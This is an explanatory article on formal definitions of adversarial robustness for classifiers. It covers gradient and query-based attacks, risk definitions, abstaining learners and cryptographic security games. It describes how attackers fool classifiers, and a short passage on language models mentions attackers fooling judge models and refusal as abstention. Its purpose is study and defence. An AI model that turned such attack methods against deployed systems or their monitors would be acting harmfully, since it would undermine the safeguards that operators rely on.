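# Formal definitions of adversarial robustness for classifiers, and whether computational hardness can rule out failures

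## Adversarial examples and computational security

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers study it mostly in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs by animal or files as malicious or harmless. Since 2013 they have known that a change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Whether anyone can rule out such failures is a question about computation as well as machine learning, because cryptographers have spent decades building systems that an attacker could break in principle but nobody manages to break in practice.

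### Classifiers and failing inputs

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, usually a long list of numbers, and returns a label. Theorists model inputs and labels as pairs (x, y) drawn from a probability distribution D, called the data distribution. For a photo service, D would cover every picture people might upload, weighted by how often they upload it. The ground truth is the function that assigns each input its correct label. A classifier's error rate, or risk, is the probability that h(x) differs from y for a pair drawn at random from D. Engineers estimate it on labelled examples kept out of training.

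An error rate is an average over the inputs a classifier receives. A malware detector that fails on one file in a million has an excellent error rate, but it offers little protection if an attacker can find that file. A failing input is one that the classifier gets wrong, and an adversarial example is a failing input that somebody makes by slightly changing a correctly classified one. The perturbation budget is the maximum size of that change under a stated distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the number of changed bits. For images, the budget is a proxy for what a person would notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard example, in which two pictures of a panda look identical to a person but the network classifies only the first correctly.

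Attackers usually find these inputs by gradient search. Most classifiers compute a score before returning a label. With two labels, the score can be a number g(x) that is positive for one label and negative for the other. The gradient of the score gives, for each input value, how fast the score rises as that value increases. Anyone who has the classifier's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can compute the gradient with little computation, using the same procedure as training. Starting from an input with a positive score, the attacker repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, moving the input back within the budget if it has left, until the label flips or the score stops falling.

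Two groups first reported this. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, presented in 2013 and posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) ran gradient search against detectors of malicious PDF files, allowing the attacker to add keywords to a file but not remove them. Five to ten additions got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time, and the attack worked nearly as well when the attacker searched against a copy of the detector trained on 100 samples. Neural networks resisted better, but because their score was so flat in places that the search had no gradient to follow. Adding a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files overcame this. Later in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial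 examples. They produced one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified, while changes found by search, about a sixteenth as large, left none.

The flat-score episode illustrates that a search may find no adversarial examples either because none exist or because the search was poor. Much of the later work on attacks and defences depends on distinguishing these two cases.

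### A linear classifier, worked through

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is below:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The gradient of a linear classifier's score with respect to the input is the list of weights, which is the same at every input, so an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to search for an adversarial perturbation.

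Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes n = 3,072 input values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may move each value by at most 0.03, which is fewer than 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 off the score. That is nothing much, but all 3,072 of them pull the same way:

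0.03 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.92

An image with an initial score of +0.5 ends at −0.42 and gets the other label, ignoring pixel values already at 0 or 1, which can move in only one direction.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. If each of n input values can change by ε and the weights have average size m, the score can shift by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε. At the same weight size, the shift for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, would be about 45.

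Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down by 0.03, the effects mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and the typical shift is 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the directed shift. To flip the image with a score of +0.5, the noise would have to produce a shift thirty times its typical size, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of coin tosses, puts the chance of that below 1 in 10^195. Failing inputs near this image are therefore extremely rare among the changes an attacker could make, but their rarity alone doesn't protect the classifier, because anyone with the weights can compute one immediately.

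Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the same arithmetic explains adversarial examples in deep networks, because these networks behave too much like linear models. Their one-step attack, now known as the fast gradient sign method, takes the gradient of a network's training cost, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by ε in that direction. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. The explanation has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced where a network's output bends along a straight path between two inputs, and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The worked example therefore shows that adversarial examples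 don't require exotic nonlinearity, but it doesn't establish why deep networks have them.

### What "hard to find" means

Cryptographers use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to define precisely what it means for something to exist without anyone being able to find it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists call such algorithms efficient and consider an algorithm that needs 2^n steps infeasible for large n.

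An NP search problem is the task of finding a solution that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Finding the prime factors of a large number is an example, since multiplying them checks the answer. Finding an adversarial example is another, at least when any label other than the original image's counts as wrong, since an algorithm can measure the distance to the original, run the classifier, and compare the labels. If every NP search problem had an efficient algorithm, an efficient attacker could find an adversarial example whenever one existed.

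A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Many instances, perhaps nearly all that arise in practice, may still be easy. A problem is hard on average if no efficient algorithm solves more than a small share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because a scheme would protect very few users if only a few of its keys were hard to guess.

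A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert in the average case. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input with that output, except with a tiny probability. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) describe the existence of such functions as a minimal assumption of cryptography, since so many cryptographic tasks imply it. Cryptographers use one-way functions to build digital signatures, among other things. The holder of a secret key attaches a short string to a message, and anyone can verify the string with a matching public key. No efficient attacker without the secret key can produce a valid string for a new message, even after seeing a signature on another one. Valid forgeries still exist, and an attacker with unlimited time could find one by trying every string of the right length.

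Cryptographers define "tiny" in terms of a security parameter, a number n (often the length of the key in bits) that a scheme's designers can raise to make attacks harder. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not. The standard is this strict so that an attacker who repeats an attack with a negligible chance of success polynomially many times still has only a negligible chance of succeeding.

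A security reduction ties a particular scheme to a hard problem by proving that any successful attacker on the scheme can be turned into a solver for the problem. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which the solver succeeds about as often as the attacker and takes about as long. Many reductions are looser. If one loses a factor of a million in success probability, an attacker who wins one time in a thousand yields a solver that wins only one time in a billion, which may be consistent with the problem being as hard as people believe. Barthe also separates concrete statements, which give actual bounds on time and success, from asymptotic ones, which describe what happens as the security parameter grows. An asymptotic theorem by itself gives no figure for a system of a fixed size.

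All of this rests on unproven assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions. The evidence for them is that capable people have long tried and failed to break the candidates, and that evidence can change. *Anthropicu tehisaru leidis kvantkindlates krüptostandardites võimaliku mõra*, from the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR Novaator, reports that an Anthropic language model found a new algorithm for some of the problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers. In real applications, the algorithm is slower than existing attacks. The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026) reports a later, separate announcement, in December 2026, that unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies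 saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

### Collisions in SHA-256

SHA-256, a standard hash function, clearly illustrates the difference between whether something exists and whether it can be found. It maps a file of practically any length to a 256-bit fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist because there are 2^257 strings of 257 bits but only 2^256 possible fingerprints.

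The generic way to find a collision in a 256-bit hash function is to hash many inputs and look for two with the same output. Hashing k inputs gives about k²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1 in 2^256, so a match becomes likely once k reaches roughly 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that computed 10^21 hashes per second would need about eleven billion years to compute that many.

An attacker might do better by exploiting the function's design, and cryptanalysts have made real progress on weakened versions. SHA-256 applies its mixing step 64 times. For twelve years the best published collision attack reached 31 steps. In 2026 the record moved to 37 and then 38, at a cost of about 2^104 operations for 38 steps, which nobody can carry out; an attack on 36 steps costs about 2^58, which is practical. As of late 2026 nobody has published a collision for the full function. (A short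 program that prints one must nevertheless exist, for the same counting reason, which makes it awkward to say what "infeasible" means for a single fixed function.)

Random guessing is hopeless against both SHA-256 and the linear classifier. An attacker can still fool the classifier because its weights show whether to raise or lower each input value. With SHA-256, a small change to the input scrambles the whole fingerprint, and nobody has found a slope that an attacker could follow through all 64 steps.

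### Two claims about a classifier

Someone who calls a classifier robust may therefore be making either of two claims, which differ in what they rule out:

- The nonexistence claim: for nearly every input from the data distribution, there is no failing input within the perturbation budget.
- The infeasibility claim: no attacker with stated resources finds a failing input within the budget, except with small probability, whether or not one exists.

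If no adversarial examples exist, no attacker can find one, however powerful, so the nonexistence claim implies the infeasibility claim. The converse does not hold, because adversarial examples could exist but be computationally infeasible to find.

People who knew cryptography had good reason to like the weaker claim, because their field had got round a similar obstacle. Two people who share a short key cannot securely encrypt messages much longer than the key against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who can try every key and see which one yields a sensible message. Under standard assumptions, they can do so against an attacker with bounded computing power, which is enough for many practical purposes. By 2019 theorists had shown that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some idealised data distributions, so Garg and colleagues asked whether assuming a bounded attacker would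 work for classifiers too. They took some encouragement from the number of possible changes to an input. In the 3,072-value image above, moving every value up or down by 0.03 already allows 2^3,072 changes, too many to try one by one. They also wrote that there was virtually no evidence yet on whether the approach was promising.

An obvious weakness of the analogy is that cryptographers choose functions that give an attacker nothing to guide a search, while engineers choose classifiers they can train by following gradients. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients just as easily by the same procedure and use them to guide the search, so a large space of possible changes does not protect the classifier. Any claim that attacking a classifier is computationally infeasible therefore needs another source of hardness.

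## Definitions that require no failing input to exist

To state the nonexistence claim precisely, theorists define a condition on a single input and then ask how likely a random input is to meet it.

Take an input x and a perturbation budget ε, and write B(x, ε) for the ball around x, meaning every input within distance ε of it. A classifier h is locally robust at x if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε).

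A classifier is locally robust at an input if no change within the budget alters the label. A certificate is a checked proof of a property like this for a particular input. Local robustness doesn't imply that the label is right, since a classifier that labels every picture "panda" is locally robust everywhere.

Robust risk extends the idea to the whole data distribution D. It is the probability that a random input has at least one failing input in its ball:

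R(h, ε) = Pr [ there is an x′ in B(x, ε) on which h fails ], with x drawn from D.

A robust risk of 0.03 means that for 97% of inputs, no perturbation within the budget makes the classifier fail. The other 3% count equally, regardless of how many failing perturbations each has or how long an attacker would need to find one. Computational risk, the subject of the next section, takes that time into account.

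The formula leaves open what "fails" means.

### Three accounts of failure

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, and sorted them by what each compares with the classifier's answer at the altered input. With c for the ground truth, they are:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer differs from its own answer on the original input.
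- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the correct label of the original input.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered input itself.

A one-dimensional example shows how the definitions differ. Inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the correct label is "positive" for numbers of at least 0 and "negative" below that, and the classifier applies exactly this rule. The attacker's budget is 0.2, which is enough to move the positive input 0.15 to −0.05, which the classifier labels "negative". The new output differs from both the original output and the original label, so this is a failure under the first two definitions. The same is true for every input within 0.2 of the threshold. Those inputs fill 0.4 of an interval of length 2, so the risk under both definitions is 0.2. But "negative" is the correct label for −0.05, and the classifier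 is correct on every other input too, so its error-region risk is 0.

Suppose training had put the classifier's threshold at 0.1 instead. The classifier would then be wrong on inputs between 0 and 0.1, for an ordinary error rate of 0.05. The first two definitions still give a risk of 0.2. But an attacker can push any input between −0.2 and 0.3 into the interval of errors, which raises the error-region risk to 0.25, so neither kind of risk is always larger than the other.

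With other ground truths, the gap can be as large as possible. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) consider strings of bits whose correct label depends on whether a chosen set of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any bit in that set changes the correct label, so a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at a budget of one bit.

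In these cases the first two definitions raise a false alarm, but they can also miss a real problem. Diochnos and colleagues worked out the risks for conjunctions, which are rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings, the true rule lists 5 bits, and the learned rule lists the same 5 plus 95 more. The learned rule almost always answers "no", and it is wrong only when the true answer is "yes", about 3% of the time. By their formula, an attacker has to flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks very robust. But the attacker needs at most 6 flips to reach an input where the answer is wrong, since setting the true rule's 5 bits to 1 is usually enough.

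The three definitions are equivalent under two conditions. If the correct label is constant within the ball, so that c(x′) = c(x), the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. If the classifier also labels the original input correctly, so that h(x) = c(x), the prediction-change definition is equivalent to them too. Both conditions usually seem safe to assume for small changes to a photograph, because people would give the two pictures the same label and experimenters can use only images that the classifier labels correctly.

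Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region definition as the default. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it, and call it "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball". The error-region definition is the only one of the three under which a perfect classifier always has zero risk. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that under the corrupted-instance definition, when the budget covers the whole input space, the classifier with the lowest risk gives every input the same label. Under the error-region definition, the ground truth still has the lowest risk. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts the error-region definition for the more practical reason that its learning problems put a lot of probability near the boundary between the labels.

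The error-region definition requires knowing the correct label of inputs that may never occur in the data. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every string in the data agree, and the correct label is either "the first bit" or "the second bit". No amount of data can settle which, and the difference doesn't affect ordinary accuracy. But flipping one of the two bits makes the candidates disagree, so any answer the classifier gives there is wrong under one of them. Averaged over the two candidates, every classifier has an error-region risk of at least one half. The corrupted-instance definition avoids this problem because it needs only the label of the original input, which a labelled test set supplies. It is therefore much easier to measure, and most experiments report it. A theorem about bit strings may not apply to an experiment on photographs unless both use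 the same definition or the correct label is constant within the budget.

### Boundary volume

One can also separate the question of whether a classifier is stable from the question of whether it is right. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, define the boundary volume of a classifier at radius r as the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point with a different predicted label:

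Bdry(h, r) = Pr [ there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ r and h(x + z) ≠ h(x) ].

Here ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. This risk is the prediction-change risk under another name, and its definition doesn't use correct labels. Their robust risk is the corrupted-instance version, the probability that some change of length at most r makes the classifier's answer differ from the label y that came with x.

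The two are related by a short argument. Take any labelled input (x, y) that counts towards the robust risk, so that h(x + z) ≠ y for some allowed z. If h(x) ≠ y, the classifier was already wrong and the input counts towards its ordinary error. If h(x) = y, then h(x + z) differs from h(x), and x lies within r of the boundary. Every such input falls under one heading or the other, so

robust risk ≤ boundary volume + ordinary error.

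Robust risk also has a lower bound. If h gives two different labels within the ball around x, at least one differs from y, so robust risk is at least as large as boundary volume. It is also at least as large as ordinary error. The threshold classifier at 0.1 has boundary volume 0.2 and error 0.05, and its robust risk of 0.2 is the smallest value these bounds allow.

A classifier with small error and small boundary volume therefore has small robust risk, but low error alone guarantees very little. Suppose the correct threshold rule has its label flipped on five stretches, each 0.0001 wide, centred on −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The error rate is only 1 in 4,000, but every input is within 0.2 of a flipped stretch, so the boundary volume is 1, and so is the risk under all three accounts of failure. Lange and colleagues similarly describe fragile classifiers as having many tiny islands that random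 inputs rarely hit but that an attacker can reach with a small change.

Boundary volume grows faster with r when the boundary is more intricate. Lange and colleagues bound this growth with a number K such that the boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius. When inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in d dimensions, K stays below a fixed constant for a ball, however large d is. Under the same distribution, a general convex region can need a K of order d^(1/4), and a label that depends on which sides of m flat boundaries the input lies can need a K proportional to m. Finding an accurate classifier with a small K is a separate problem that concerns the hardness of training.

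### Which changes the attacker may make

Everything so far takes the ball as given. Researchers usually define it with one of the three distances from the introduction, none of which matches what an attacker can do to a physical object or a file. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning that stickers on a stop sign, a change of lighting, or a rotation all exceed any plausible Euclidean radius without changing what the image means. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a large change under all the usual distances, though hardly anybody would notice it. Enlarging the ball doesn't fix this, because a ball big enough to include the shifted picture also includes pictures that look obviously different and, at some point, pictures of other things.

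Removing the limit goes too far the other way. As Gluch and colleagues put it, the attacker could then repaint the stop sign as a yield sign. What they would like is to restrict the attacker to images of "the same class of object", but nobody has a formal definition of that. (If they did, they would more or less have the classifier.)

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, think the set of permitted inputs should come from a real system and a real attacker. They distinguish five cases:

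- The attacker receives a random input and may make only changes that nobody can see.
- The attacker receives an input and must preserve its content. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, since viewers will put up with it.
- The attacker may submit anything that looks ordinary, such as a disguised face that doesn't alarm a guard.
- The attacker may submit anything that delivers a payload. Spam and malware are like this, and their authors write them from scratch.
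- The attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

More than fifty papers on defences had used rules closest to the first case, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real example. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, so that popular example doesn't work. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes raise the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier.

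They tested this on a well-known defence for handwritten digits, which its designers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Altering only the background, which left the digit legible, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line at random across the image also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries. Both changes far exceed the 0.3 limit, so the designers had never claimed that the defence would withstand them. But a user who took "robust" in its ordinary sense would have been badly misled.

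The main argument for distance balls is that they make measurement possible. To score a classifier on an altered image, an experimenter needs a correct label for it, and within a small ball they can reuse the original label, again assuming that the true label is constant nearby. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors and an inventor of the fast gradient sign method, had meant the small-change problem as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 it hadn't, because the best defences optimised the toy measure directly and did not generalise. In his own subsection of the paper, he also disagreed with part of its argument. He argued that the volume of inputs on which a classifier errs matters less for security than whether the errors are easy to find and repeat, as they are with his own attack. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often attackers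 are present. In one of the paper's comparisons, between three image classifiers, the benefit of a robust model outweighed its extra errors only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the ball as a necessary but not sufficient test. This seems about right, because a classifier with a high robust risk for tiny changes is vulnerable to any attacker who can make them, while a low robust risk rules out only attacks that use those changes.

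### Arbitrary inputs and the option to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, leave the attacker unrestricted and relax the classifier's job instead. If a classifier has to answer every time, no guarantee is possible. Some inputs are so unlike the training data that their labels are anybody's guess. And if the classifier is wrong on even one input, the attacker can submit that input over and over until nearly all its answers are wrong. This holds under the error-region definition too, so defining failure more carefully doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore allow the classifier to abstain. They also let it see the inputs as a batch before it decides when to do so. The order of play is:

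1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on n labelled examples from the data distribution.
2. The attacker receives n fresh inputs from the same distribution and replaces as many as desired with anything at all. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the classifier, the training data and the learner's code.
3. The learner examines the resulting batch, without labels, and chooses which inputs to answer and which to reject.

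The guarantee assumes that the ground truth belongs to a known class of functions with VC dimension d. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is: it is the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does, wrong answers make up at most a share α of the batch, and the learner's rule rejects at most a share α of the original, unaltered inputs, where

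α = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For a class with d = 10 and a million inputs of each kind, α is about 2%. The introduction's linear classifiers on 3,072 values have d = 3,073. For them, α is about 36% with a million inputs of each kind, which is almost useless, and reaching 1.4% takes a billion of each.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h that fits all the training labels. It then searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction α of the test batch. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again using the remaining inputs. It stops when there is no such classifier. Each search is an ordinary training run on a modified data set, in which the training examples appear many times with h's labels and the remaining test inputs appear once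 with the opposite labels.

Few wrong answers remain when the search stops, because the ground truth agrees with h on all the training examples and so is itself a possible rival. If h were still wrong on remaining inputs that made up more than a share α of the batch, the ground truth would disagree with it there, and the search would have continued. The final rule also rejects few unaltered inputs. Every round removes more than a share α of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/α rounds, and the rule combines only a few classifiers from a limited class. It accepts all n training examples by construction, and such a rule is unlikely to do that and then reject many new inputs from the same distribution.

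The error here shrinks only in proportion to the square root of d/n, compared with d/n in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker took one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies by changing one pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. These copies made up half of the test batch. SelectiveNet, an existing abstaining classifier that decides what to reject without looking at the batch, was wrong on 77% of the inputs it answered, compared with 0.02% on ordinary letters. The simplified version trained a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejected whatever looked too much like test data. With a suitable cut-off, it had a low error rate and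 a low rejection rate on ordinary letters, because thousands of copies of one odd letter are easy to spot as a group.

The guarantee needs no cryptographic assumption, even though the attacker knows a great deal. Much of its strength comes from letting the learner commit after the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues had observed that this order gives a defender a large advantage. A service that must answer each request as it arrives can't wait for a batch, although it could still go back and flag suspicious inputs at the end of the day. The guarantee also limits errors only as a share of the batch. An error rate of 2% on a million inputs is 20,000 wrong answers, and an attacker may need only one. The learner may reject any number of altered inputs, so an attacker who alters everything may get everything rejected. That is acceptable where a person reviews the rejects, but less so in a car approaching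 a junction. Finally, the guarantee depends on some member of the class being exactly right. If the best member errs on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee to keep both the error rate and the rejection rate below about 3.5%.

Rejectron also assumes a subroutine that finds the best-fitting member of the class, which is computationally hard for many classes. Later work has tried to avoid this subroutine. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms for classes such as linear classifiers that keep running time manageable as the number of input values grows. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial to the training data, then filters the test inputs to decide which to answer. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), many such algorithms have appeared in a short time, and they make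 assumptions about the training distribution but none about the test inputs. For linear classifiers, *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also drops the assumption about the training data, but its learner needs to make queries as well as receive examples.

### When there is no correct label

All of these definitions compare an output with a label, but a system that writes free text has no list of labels. Rando and colleagues argue that failure becomes subjective for language models. Developers want helpful and harmless answers, attackers want harmful ones, and whether an answer counts as either is a matter of judgement. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which makes mistakes and which an attacker may also be able to fool.

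The small ball around each input also loses its purpose for language models. With images, the right answer depends on the input, and replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, so it made sense to keep the attacker close to the original. A rule that a model should never produce harmful text applies to every input, so there is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker submit anything. The ball at least let people compare one image defence with another, and Rando and colleagues see no bounded task that could do the same for language models. A language model can easily abstain by refusing a request, but a model that refuses everything is useless. Goldwasser and colleagues could measure this loss of usefulness by counting rejections of ordinary inputs, but for an open-ended assistant, people first have to agree on which requests it should have answered.

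## Definitions that require failing inputs to be infeasible to find

A classifier with a high robust risk may still be safe to use if nobody can find its failing inputs. Garg and colleagues define this kind of safety using a security game, a standard tool of cryptography in which a challenger runs the system as designed and an attacker tries to make it fail. The system is secure if attackers with bounded resources rarely win. In the game for digital signatures, for example, the attacker wins by forging a signature on a new message.

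### The security game for classifiers

The game needs a data distribution D, a learning algorithm L and a perturbation budget of b changed bits. (Garg and colleagues use bit strings by default, but their definition also works with other distances.) It has three steps:

1. The challenger draws labelled examples from D and runs L on them, which produces a classifier h.
2. The challenger draws one more labelled example (x, y) from D and gives both the input and its label to the attacker.
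3. The attacker may query h on any inputs and draw further examples from D. It then submits an input x′.

If the attacker submits x unchanged, it wins if h(x) ≠ y. If it submits anything else, it wins only if all of these hold:

- x′ differs from x in at most b bits.
- h(x′) ≠ y, so the classifier's answer is not the correct label of the original input.
- h(x′) ≠ ⋆.

A classifier can output the special symbol ⋆ instead of a label to signal tampering, much as Rejectron can abstain. Rejectron examines a whole batch of inputs after the attacker has chosen them, while this classifier must be fixed before the attack and judge each input separately. But its attacker has limited computing power.

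Unchanged inputs need their own rule because a classifier could otherwise lower its risk by refusing to answer. A classifier that returns ⋆ for every input has an ordinary risk of 1, since ⋆ is never the correct label. If the third condition also applied to unchanged inputs, no attacker could beat this classifier, and its risk under attack would be 0. Under the actual rules, an attacker who submits the original input always wins.

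An attacker who only triggers the tampering signal ⋆ does not win, which may make the definition too lenient on the classifier. Garg and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that has to output a label in real time even if the input looks suspicious. Such a classifier cannot output ⋆, so the third condition does not apply.

The rules use the corrupted-instance definition of failure. Garg and colleagues also mention the error-region version, in which the attacker needs h(x′) ≠ c(x′). It then makes sense to let the attacker also query the ground truth c, because otherwise it may not be able to tell whether it has won.

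### Computational risk

Garg and colleagues measure an attacker's computing power by circuit size. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates for inputs of one length, and its size is the number of gates. The attacker's circuit also has special gates that return the classifier's answer to a query. The computational risk of L is the highest winning probability that any circuit of size s can achieve:

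C(L, b, s) is the maximum of Pr[A wins] over all attackers A of size at most s that change at most b bits.

The probability covers the training examples, the test input and any random choices by the learner or the attacker.

An attacker that always returns x unchanged wins exactly as often as h makes an ordinary error, so computational risk is never below the ordinary error rate. Now suppose that s has no limit and that h always gives a label. The attacker can query every string within b bits of x and submit one that h gets wrong, if there is one. It therefore wins whenever the ball around x contains a failing input, and the probability of that is the robust risk, averaged over training runs. For strings of 3,072 bits and a budget of 10, the ball contains about 2 × 10^28 strings, far too many for anyone to query. For sizes in between,

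ordinary error ≤ computational risk ≤ robust risk.

Claiming that failing inputs are infeasible to find adds something to the claim that none exist only if computational risk stays well below robust risk for attacks of every size a real attacker could run.

To define security, Garg and colleagues consider a family of classification problems, one for each n, where n sets the length of the input. A learner is computationally robust with risk at most R(n) if, for every polynomial s(n), there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

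C(L, b(n), s(n)) ≤ R(n) + negl(n).

The definition of a secure signature scheme has no R(n), because an attacker can't win the game without forging a signature. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of ordinary inputs loses 2% of games to an attacker who does nothing, so R(n) has to be at least 0.02. R(n) should also be well below the robust risk, since otherwise the inequality is trivially true. Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to construct classifiers for which the gap between R(n) and the robust risk is provably large.

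### What the attacker sees and where it starts

In the default game, the attacker can query the classifier but can't see its weights. Queries alone are enough to attack the linear classifier from the introduction. The attacker draws one image with each label and repeatedly halves the segment between them, which after a dozen or so queries gives an image whose score is barely above zero. Slightly raising one input value then flips the label if its weight is negative and leaves the label unchanged if the weight is positive. After about 3,100 queries, the attacker knows the signs of all 3,072 weights and can use them to push the score down. Garg and colleagues note that the game can also be defined with white-box access, as long as the classifier's description has polynomial size. A guarantee against white-box attackers is stronger, and anyone who publishes a classifier's weights needs it.

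The challenger picks the starting input. If the attacker could pick it, no classifier with an appreciable error rate would withstand the test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, because at an error rate of 1%, 459 ordinary inputs are enough to find an error with probability 99%. Having the challenger pick a fresh input allows imperfect classifiers to meet the definition, but the guarantee then covers only attacks that start from inputs the attacker did not choose. Malware authors can write whatever file they like, so a low computational risk gives their victims little assurance. The bound also applies to each input separately, so at R(n) = 0.01, an attacker who plays a thousand rounds may win about ten of them.

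A claim about a learner differs from one about a fixed classifier because every game includes a new training run, and the adversary's winning probability is an average over these runs. An average of 0.01 could mean that the adversary wins 1% of games against every trained classifier, or that one training run in a hundred produces a classifier it always beats. Garg and colleagues describe a variant that separates these cases by requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a classifier with computational risk at most ε.

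For a fixed classifier, the game has no training step. It then matters little whether the adversary gets query access or the weights, because the maximum is taken over every circuit up to size s, including circuits with the weights built in. Such circuits can also contain other precomputed facts about the classifier, which makes infeasibility hard to define for a single network.

### Asymptotic and concrete bounds

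The definition with R(n) + negl(n) is asymptotic, so it limits attackers only as n grows. For small n, a polynomial can be larger than an exponential. An attacker with n^10 steps can try every n-bit string when n is as large as 58, since 58^10 is larger than 2^58. When n is 256, the same attacker can try only one string in 2^176. Garg and colleagues point out that bounded and unbounded attackers differ little at small n, and that the negligible term absorbs whatever advantage this gives.

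A concrete bound instead states, for specific values of t and ε, that no attacker running in time t wins with probability above R + ε. It needs both values because attackers can trade running time for success probability. For example, an attacker with time to try 2^80 of a cipher's 2^128 possible keys finds the right one with probability 2^−48. Garg and colleagues consider the two forms equally valid and chose the asymptotic one partly because reductions usually produce negligible terms. The concrete form seems clearly better for a system intended for use, because it covers the size at which the system will run.

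A definition can also limit the attacker's number of queries but not its computing power. Barthe calls this the information-theoretic setting. The bound on the attacker's success is then a function of the number of queries and holds without a hardness assumption.

### Falsifiability

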